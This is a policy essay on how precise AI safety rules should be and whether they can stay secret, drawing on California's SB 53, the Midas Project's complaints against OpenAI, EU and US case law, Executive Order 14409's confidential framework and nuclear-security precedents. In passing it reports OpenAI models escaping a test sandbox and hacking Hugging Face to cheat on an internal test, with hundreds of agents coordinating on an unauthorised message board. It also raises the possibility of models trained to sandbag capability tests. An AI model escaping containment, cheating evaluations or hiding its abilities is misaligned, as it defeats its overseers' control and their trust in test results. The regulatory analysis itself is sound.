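The most sensitive details mostly belong to practices that Schuett and colleagues would leave general anyway. They would do so not for secrecy, but because they consider the science behind model evaluations "more art than science" for now and expect the best ways of preventing misuse to change. Even so, following their advice would postpone much of the conflict between rules specific enough to enforce and rules safe to publish. The conflict would grow once testing methods had settled and regulators began to prescribe them.

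### What exact wording provides

The invented rule on biological weapons required safeguards if a model gave people without specialist training "significant help". Suppose two developers apply it. One asks its model plain questions, gets poor answers and releases it. The other spends months on elicitation, finds that its model helps a great deal, and has to delay the release while it adds safeguards. Both have followed the rule as they understood it, but the more careful developer is at a disadvantage. If the rule had specified the elicitation methods and the score that would trigger safeguards, both developers would have had to do the same work and face the same consequences.

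Specific rules would also let officials compare results. OpenAI's o3 appeared no better at virology than its predecessor in one test format and clearly better in another, so comparing two companies' scores tells officials little unless both used the same format. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws dealing with frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Officials will struggle to rank these frameworks too if each company defines its own levels of danger.

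Exact wording gives companies fair notice of what is illegal and protects them from biased officials. A ministry that dislikes a company could accuse it of failing to act "responsibly" on almost any evidence, but would have more trouble doing so if the law required a particular test and the company had passed it.

Specific requirements also help auditors, who can check whether the company ran a required test, who ran it and how the model scored. If the rule is only a general principle, an auditor can offer only an opinion on whether the company followed it, and the company can hire someone who disagrees. The company has an even greater advantage in court. If it is accused of not taking "reasonable steps", it can call its own engineers as witnesses, and they probably know more about the model than any witness for the state.

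### Scoring promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. The commitments included no criteria for judging this, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions and wrote their own criteria. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

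The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private.

For someone drafting a rule, the disagreements between the scorers matter more than the scores. Two of the researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. If each had answered "yes" at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so the result is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core cause, along with uneven detail in the companies' documents. The scorers were colleagues on the same project, and a prosecutor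 and a company's lawyer would have much more reason to disagree.

One of the vaguest commitments was to work on "protecting children". The researchers gave Meta the point for its partnership with Thorn, an organisation that combats child sexual abuse, even though encryption on Meta's platforms makes such abuse harder to detect. Because the commitment was so vague, they gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, regardless of what else the company was doing. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.

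The study can't show how much better wording would have helped, because nobody scored the companies against a precise version of the same promises. Alexanian and colleagues' work on DNA screening gives some idea, since shared criteria reduced disputes much more for regulated viruses than overall. Precision helps less when nobody knows the subject well enough to apply the definition.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

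California's SB 53 made some companies' promises binding, and a dispute over wording followed within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published safety framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release would have broken the law.

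Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

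The two sides also disagreed about what the model could do. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, citing proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Adding a clause to the framework, such as "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy", would have settled the argument about wording without helping an attacker. Deciding whether the model was autonomous enough would have required an agreed test with a pass mark, which is closer to the kind of detail a regulator might want to keep secret. Much, but not all, of the precision that enforcement needs is therefore harmless to publish.

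At the time, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported another complaint from the Midas Project. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said the company had not done so for its new Astra models. Outsiders can check this sort of promise more easily because they can see whether a document has been published.

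In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a very broad legal category, so prosecutors don't always need an exact rule to start a case, but winning without one may be harder.

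SB 53 adopts the flexible part of what Schuett and colleagues recommend without much of the supervision. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that the law basically lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February that his office was "beefing up" its in-house knowledge of AI (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). If the supervision had come first, an official might have noticed the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework before the company had a model to release.

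### How exact rules fail

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal test. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. He had also written a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53. A general duty to prevent serious harm might have covered the incident even though nobody had foreseen it.

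Exact definitions exclude cases that narrowly miss them. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so a foreseeable accident that would kill 40 people doesn't count.

A month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to require companies to strengthen their security and monitor models during training and testing. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, warned that such requirements could become a "moat" around established firms, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Even when specific requirements apply equally to all companies, a start-up may find them much harder to pay for.

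Companies can also follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of gaming the rules. An AI developer could similarly train its model to do badly on the questions in a compulsory test of dangerous abilities. A rule that specifies the required result but not the method prevents some of this gaming, although somebody still has to measure the result.

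Specific rules go out of date too. If a regulation names an elicitation method and researchers then invent a better one, a developer can legally keep using the old method and report that its model is harmless. Schuett and colleagues expect legislation to be the slowest kind of text to update, and warn that technical standards can also be slow when many parties have to agree on them.

Regulators can begin with too much detail, as they did with American nuclear power. Their initial requirements for power plants were specific and burdensome, yet didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From the 1990s they moved towards a more principle-based approach. These regulators had started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators know less than the industry they oversee, so their first detailed rules could well be worse.

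These failures weaken the case for relying only on exact rules, but a vague duty alone wouldn't solve the problems with the White House commitments and SB 53. Under a mixed structure like that of the chemical weapons ban, a developer would have to pass exact minimum tests but couldn't use an outdated pass to excuse ignoring a danger it knows about.

### Who needs to read the exact wording?

A safety rule can be specific without being public, so the arguments for specific rules don't by themselves justify publishing them. A developer has to read a test protocol to follow it. An auditor needs a copy to check the developer's work, a regulator needs one to compare companies, and a judge would need one to decide a case. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, all these readers might number a few hundred. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the finer points of a commitment into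 appendices or supporting documents to keep the main text readable. A regulator could also restrict who sees such an appendix, if the courts allowed it.

Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a bad rule. A few rich companies and the officials who supervise them could agree on a lenient test, and the public would learn only that every model had passed. Schuett and colleagues warn regulators about industry capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they are supposed to control. Johnston could criticize SB 53 for setting a low minimum standard because the text of the law was public.

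Outsiders also help expose weak enforcement. The Midas Project made its first accusation by comparing OpenAI's published framework with what the company disclosed about GPT-5.3-Codex. If both documents had been confidential, the public would have had to trust the attorney general's office to make the same comparison, and that office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

But the Midas Project needed to know what level of risk triggered the safeguards, which safeguards OpenAI had promised, and how OpenAI had rated the model. That information wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack, and the Midas Project didn't need the questions in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The objection to secrecy is therefore strongest for thresholds, duties and promised safeguards, which are also the safest parts of a rule to publish.

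Outsiders can't tell how demanding a test is if they know only that the pass mark is 60%, since a score of 40% on a hard test may be more difficult to reach than 60% on an easy one. They also couldn't have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy without examining the proxy tests behind OpenAI's claim. To judge a test's quality, the public needs either the details or a report from someone who has seen them and is independent of the developer and the regulator.

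## Can developers be held to requirements that the public may not read?

A regulator could give a test protocol only to the few companies that must follow it. Whether it could enforce the protocol depends on the jurisdiction. The EU's highest court has refused to enforce unpublished rules against individuals, while an American appeals court accepted a secret rule because the person concerned had been told what to do. The leading cases arose from disputes over tennis rackets, toys, an identity check and a store of explosives, not AI.

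### Unpublished rules in Europe

In September 2005 Gottfried Heinrich had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage at Vienna airport. Security staff told him he couldn't take them on board, and when he boarded with them anyway, they made him leave the plane. The European Commission had published its aviation security regulation in the EU's Official Journal, but not the annex that listed the prohibited articles, so Heinrich couldn't look up the rule he had supposedly broken.

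The European Court of Justice ruled in *Heinrich* (2009) that an unpublished annex to the EU's aviation security law could not impose obligations on individuals. People must be able to find out exactly what the law requires of them, and for an EU regulation that means publication in the Official Journal. The ruling left room for some secrecy. The aviation law also kept its acceptance tests for screening equipment secret, and passengers don't have to follow those. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could probably keep its methods of checking a model secret, but not a list of things every developer must do.

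Developers are easier to reach than passengers, because the AI Office knows who they are and could send each of them an unpublished annex. But that might not be enough to make the annex enforceable against them. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), the same court held that Czech customs officials couldn't enforce an EU regulation against a wine importer before the EU had published it in Czech, even if the importer could have learned its contents some other way.

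Under EU law, a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect when the company receives it, without publication in the Official Journal. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk and fine it for refusing, so the Commission could put sensitive instructions in a decision addressed to that developer. It would have to justify each decision on the facts of one company's model, which is slower than writing one rule for all developers.

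Technical standards raise a different problem, because the organisations that write them often sell them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety, including one for chemistry sets. Industry bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission refused to release the four standards, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards body. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the public interest in being able to read them outweighed the standards body's commercial interests.

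The AI Act relies on the same kind of standards. If one of them contained an elicitation protocol for frontier models, anyone could ask the Commission for a copy, and the commercial argument for refusing would probably fail. The Commission would do better to argue that disclosure would harm public security. The EU's law on access to documents has a separate exception for that, and a public interest in disclosure can't override it. The toy case didn't test this exception or settle whether a standard could keep its legal effects if the Commission withheld it on security grounds.

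### Unpublished rules in the United States

In July 2002 John Gilmore, a civil liberties activist, tried to fly from California to the Washington area without showing identification. Airline staff told him he could show it or accept a more thorough search. He refused both, didn't fly, and sued. The government wouldn't let him read the identification policy, because a statute allowed it to withhold sensitive information about transport security.

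The appeals court in *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006) read the policy in private and upheld it. The court rejected Gilmore's argument that a hidden rule was unconstitutionally vague, because airline staff had given him actual notice by telling him what he had to do, and because the policy carried no criminal penalties.

A developer that holds a copy of a confidential protocol has better notice than Gilmore, who heard about the policy at an airport. But Gilmore only missed his flight, so his case gives much less support to a secret rule that prosecutors enforce, such as a hidden definition under the Sanders and Casar bill, which provides for prison terms.

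The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to many government records, similarly requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An agency can't use an unpublished rule against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of it. A company that received the rule privately is therefore in a weaker position than the Czech wine importer.

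Suppose an American agency gave the invented forty-page protocol to five developers and one of them ignored it. That developer could hardly claim ignorance, but it might argue that Congress had never given the agency the power to issue the protocol. A court could decide that question after reading the text in private. Outsiders would find it much harder to challenge the agency, since they might not know the protocol existed.

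An agency that can enforce a rule against a company may still have to show that rule to the public. *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) limited one of the most convenient reasons for refusing. Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, asked for maps and data showing how far an explosion in the base's munitions stores might reach. The Navy feared this information would help someone plan an attack.

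The Navy relied on a FOIA exemption for "internal personnel rules and practices", which some lower courts had stretched to cover records that might help people get around the law. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the exemption covers only matters such as hiring and employee relations. The justices accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in protecting the data, but said it could seek protection under other exemptions, such as the one for classified information, or from Congress.

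After *Milner*, an agency can't withhold an AI protocol merely because readers might use it to evade a rule. It has to classify the protocol or use another exemption that applies, such as those for information protected by a separate statute, certain law enforcement records, and companies' confidential business information. The Trump administration has relied on several of these grounds to keep its AI framework secret.

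### What Executive Order 14409 made secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out a public procedure for using a classified test. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure models' hacking abilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

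A separate paragraph tells officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, and it doesn't mention classification. Through the framework, a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

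The order adds that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licensing scheme.

This division is sensible in principle. A good hacking benchmark may draw on knowledge of real weaknesses in national infrastructure, as Bucknall and colleagues noted, while a procedure for sending a model to officials need not reveal any. The case for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. An attacker learns very little from computing thresholds such as California's, but this threshold is a level of hacking ability, and officials might not be able to state it exactly without describing the benchmark.

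The White House then kept the framework secret as well. On 3 August an official announced that it was complete but wouldn't describe its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said that just because government documents were unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies had commented on a draft, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported that they weren't allowed to scan or photograph the final document at the meeting, so they essentially had to work from memory.

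This is stricter secrecy than a confidential protocol requires. The companies in *Axios*'s account knew roughly what officials wanted, but an engineer who wasn't in the room couldn't check the wording. If the framework ever became binding, a company could reasonably argue that seeing the document once in a meeting wasn't adequate notice of its exact terms.

The framework is voluntary, so for now the case law on secret rules largely doesn't apply to it. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, which leaves nothing to enforce and little for a court to review. But developers have reason to treat participation as more than optional. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The company had ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend two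 of its models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

### The government's testing centre stops publishing

The order also affected the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the government best placed to tell the public what secret tests had found. CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, tests frontier models and used to publish some of its results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, from the small investment site Value the Markets, attributed the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and gave national security as the reason.

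Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter he sent on 26 June 2026 to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd agreed that the NSA should help protect critical systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers. He said CAISI's public work had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and had described serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which let businesses avoid them. He asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

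Budd's DeepSeek example also shows why officials might hesitate to publish, since nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But a business choosing a model needs to know only that the weakness exists and how serious it is. CAISI could publish that warning without the prompts that exploit the weakness, whereas halting all public reports withholds both.

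The halt lasted well beyond the summer. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026).

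A centre that doesn't publish and reports informally to the White House is poorly placed to give the public an independent account of secret tests, however good its staff are.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework and related records on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

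The group asked for what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", meaning the framework's text, the terms of participation, the companies involved and the criteria for deciding who gets early access. It also asked for the legal authority behind the programme. It didn't ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds, so its request tests whether the government can keep a procedure secret rather than a dangerous test.

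Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, because an official had reportedly acknowledged this and officials had shown the document to private companies. It also listed people who needed the framework soon: California legislators about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, businesses making investments they couldn't reverse, and independent evaluators studying the same dangers as the government.

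The first release came in mid-September, when the White House science office produced 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who published extracts, found that they revealed little beyond the involvement of two senior officials (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The main reply came on 30 October and included a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the letter and the index, which covered 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with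 Protect Democracy.

| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute) and 5 (privileged government communications) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

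The claim that the framework is a national security secret seems to conflict with what the White House official said in August. Exemption 1 protects only information that officials have properly classified. The official may have spoken loosely, or the government may have classified the framework later. American rules allow classification even after someone has requested a document, but under extra conditions. Either way, the government would have to explain to a judge why the text qualifies.

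The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law mainly protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. A policy that officials wrote and showed to companies isn't obviously that kind of information, although it might include details that companies supplied.

Exemption 5 fits the draft order better than the finished framework, since much of it protects advice that officials give before a decision. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that this protection doesn't cover an agency's "working law", the final positions it applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a similar point when he filed his own request for the framework. "Final agency decisions like this are textbook public records," he told the Daily Signal, a conservative news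 site (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. Officials went further with the AI framework and showed it to people outside the government.

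Withholding the messages about trusted partners is probably the easiest to defend. The government said it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and customer lists are a standard kind of commercial secret. There may be a better reason, which Bot Mutiny doesn't mention in its summary: thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful unreleased model to choose whose computers to attack. The objection is that the government helps select the partners, and the public has an interest in knowing whether officials favour particular firms.

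Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government said the 60 pages contained no such parts. A judge could check by reading the seven-page framework in private, as the judges in *Gilmore* read the identification policy. In the documents it had reviewed by 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds.

### Why keep the framework secret?

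Mitchell reported two defences of the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still changing, without attributing either to a named official. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* said the White House didn't respond when a reporter asked for its reasons. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether officials were worried about national security, didn't want outside researchers' input or had some other reason.

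No official quoted in this coverage argued that publishing the framework would teach anyone how to build or misuse a dangerous model. The closest any came was the October letter, in which the government said that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That might include the spread of know-how, but it could equally refer to revealing the trusted partners or how officials inspect a model. The best-known secret AI framework is therefore weak evidence that governments think publishing safety requirements would spread dangerous know-how.

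Such an argument is also hard to sustain given what reporters have learned about the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its main contents, drawing on sources and other news reports. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access by the company's own employees.

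None of this is a technique for making a model more dangerous. A spy might find it useful to know that the model will stay in one secure place for up to 30 days, but Nolan has already published that. A seven-page document that also covers confidentiality and access has little room for elicitation methods, which took up much of the invented forty-page protocol. It could still contain one sensitive sentence, such as a reference to how the classified benchmark works, and that would be a reason to remove the sentence.

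The claim that the document is still evolving is a stronger practical reason for withholding it. If officials publish a first version and change it a month later, companies may have spent money preparing for the wrong requirements, and critics may treat every change as a retreat. Schuett and colleagues also favour flexible requirements while the science is immature. But officials could keep the requirements flexible without keeping them secret, by publishing a dated draft and warning companies that it would change. Companies that were not at the meeting would then at least know which version they had missed.

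Reed Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, defended the secrecy more fully than any official quoted in these reports. He agreed that keeping the whole process secret didn't inspire confidence, but thought the public was missing little. There "isn't a ball to hide yet", he wrote, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help with offensive hacking and defence. A government would want to keep that private anyway.

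His argument supports hiding what officials learn from a model, and perhaps what they plan to do with it. It doesn't justify keeping secret when a company must hand over the model or who else gets it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

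Chilson's distinction matches the one in the executive order, and it fits the evidence about what is dangerous to publish. A reader who knows how the programme works learns only whom to contact, unlike someone who sees the benchmark's tasks. The procedure and the benchmark aren't always easy to separate, because the definition of a covered model belongs to the procedure but depends on the benchmark. Officials could still publish the definition in words and keep the score secret.

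Pressure to publish came from across the political spectrum. More than two dozen organisations signed a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories told the White House that the government has a basic responsibility to share the terms of its reviews, Semafor reported. They also argued that more public discussion would help the administration pursue its own goals, including staying ahead of China.

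Protect Democracy compared the government's silence with how much the industry had published about the Hugging Face hack. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on how its models had escaped and why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 records of the AI agents' activity to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and how some 700 joined the attack. Evaluators trying to prevent a similar attack couldn't tell whether the government's framework tested for the same behaviour.

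The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could describe an attack that had already happened and begin to fix its own weaknesses, while the government may know about weaknesses that nobody has fixed. But the published accounts of the hack were far more detailed than a procedure for submitting models needs to be. If those details were safe enough to publish, any good reason for hiding the procedure must be something other than technical danger.

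### Companies that can't tell whether they are covered

By several accounts, the secret framework didn't give even the participating companies a clear rule. A source told Nolan that it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models it covers. Another source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models.

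The order's remedy is to let a developer ask officials whether its model is covered. This could work well for a few large laboratories in regular contact with the White House, and other developers can't use a private answer, as they could a public score, to stop just below the threshold. However, a developer has to know to ask. It also can't compare its answer with a competitor's, so it would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

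Smaller firms are less likely to get an answer informally. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that weren't briefed may not opt in to the reviews because they don't know enough about them. If so, secrecy would reduce the number of models the government gets to test, and the untested models would come from the firms officials probably know least about. Many of those firms, though, have less advanced systems that the framework wouldn't cover anyway.

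The framework excludes open-weight models, which spares their developers the review, though Mitchell's sources said that officials were considering including them later. Some of these developers told Nolan that the exclusion could hurt them, since customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Smaller and open-source laboratories feared that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private, and The Next Web found the same complaint in the coalition's case for publication. Publishing the framework wouldn't remove the advantage those companies gained by helping to write it, but it would let the excluded firms see what that advantage was.

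Adam Thierer and Lori Trahan disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both object to rules that outsiders can't examine. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, co-sponsors a bill that would have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI.

A group of U.S. senators asked for something close to Chilson's division. In an August 2026 letter posted on Senator Adam Schiff's website, they called for a public framework based in statute, so that companies and their customers could "understand the rules of the road". They also asked for an unclassified reply about the administration's current policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

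The White House framework is confidential, but people who have read it describe it as vague. Officials may have put all the exact details in the classified benchmark, where they arguably belong. If so, the seven pages they are withholding contain little that an attacker could use, and companies that have read them still don't know which models the framework covers.

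## How can a rule be published without its sensitive parts?

The White House separated its testing procedure from its classified benchmark but withheld both. Regulators and scientists elsewhere have published part of a sensitive document while protecting the rest. They have variously put the details in a confidential annex, required a result without prescribing a method, blacked out passages, or let some readers see more than others.

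### A public duty with a confidential annex

American nuclear power plants must be able to fight off an armed attack. Since 1979, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations have included a "design basis threat", which describes the kind of attack plant owners must prepare for.

The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section, describes the attackers in surprising detail. They have military skills and are willing to kill or be killed. They may split into several groups, enter at several points and have an insider who disables the alarms. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and the plant must also be ready for vehicle bombs and a cyberattack.

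The section gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell how many attackers to expect. The specifics are in documents the public can't read, which NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) calls "adversary characteristics documents". These contain classified material and Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive security details about nuclear sites. To see Safeguards Information, people normally need an established "need to know", an FBI criminal records check and a finding that they are trustworthy, according to the access rule reproduced by FindLaw.

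| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The general description of the attackers |
| Vetted staff at a plant who need to know | The details of the threat, protected guidance and the plant's own security plans |
| NRC staff with the right clearance | All of this, plus the threat analysis, most of which NRC does not publish |

Each owner designs a defence against the threat for its own site and describes it in security and contingency plans, as the NRC explained when it revised the public text (NRC, 2007). In April 2003, the NRC issued orders that changed the threat and the training guards needed, but it kept the specifics confidential. The plants rewrote their plans, and the NRC finished approving them eighteen months later. The guards' working procedures change too often for this kind of approval. Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, owners don't have to submit them,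 but NRC staff inspect them periodically. The NRC also stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years and gives Congress both a public and a classified summary of the results.

The public text has let outsiders challenge the rule. The rule doesn't include an attack from the air, and Public Citizen, an advocacy group, joined others in suing the NRC over the omission. They lost in a federal appeals court in 2009, but they could make their case without knowing how many attackers the secret documents describe.

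The public couldn't judge the secret details, but the companies that would have to pay for the guards could. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had removed some features from its draft description of the attack that nuclear plants must be able to repel, after the industry objected to them. The GAO didn't show that the industry had dictated the changes, but it thought the process made it look that way. The public could learn about this because the GAO's investigators could read the protected documents.

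An AI regulator could copy most of this arrangement if it had the legal power. Congress protected Safeguards Information by statute, so the NRC has a statutory ground for refusing Freedom of Information requests for it, which the Navy lacked in *Milner*. In the EU, after *Heinrich*, a confidential annex would probably have to be a decision addressed to each developer.

A leak could also do more damage, since someone who learns an elicitation method doesn't have to get past any guards to use it.

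### Rules that fix a result and leave out the method

An outcome-based rule states what a developer must achieve and leaves the method open, so publishing the rule doesn't reveal a method. The regulator still has to measure the result, and OpenAI's leaders suggested a way to do so in November 2026.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by their perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a long text and records the probability, *p*, that the model assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. Then:

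**perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)**

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss or log-perplexity. Lower is better for both. The proposal uses the score after pretraining, when the model has learned from a huge body of text, but before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

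Pachocki published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, summarised them for the Chinese technology site DoNews:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
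| About 0.76 | Solutions to mathematical problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems.

Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

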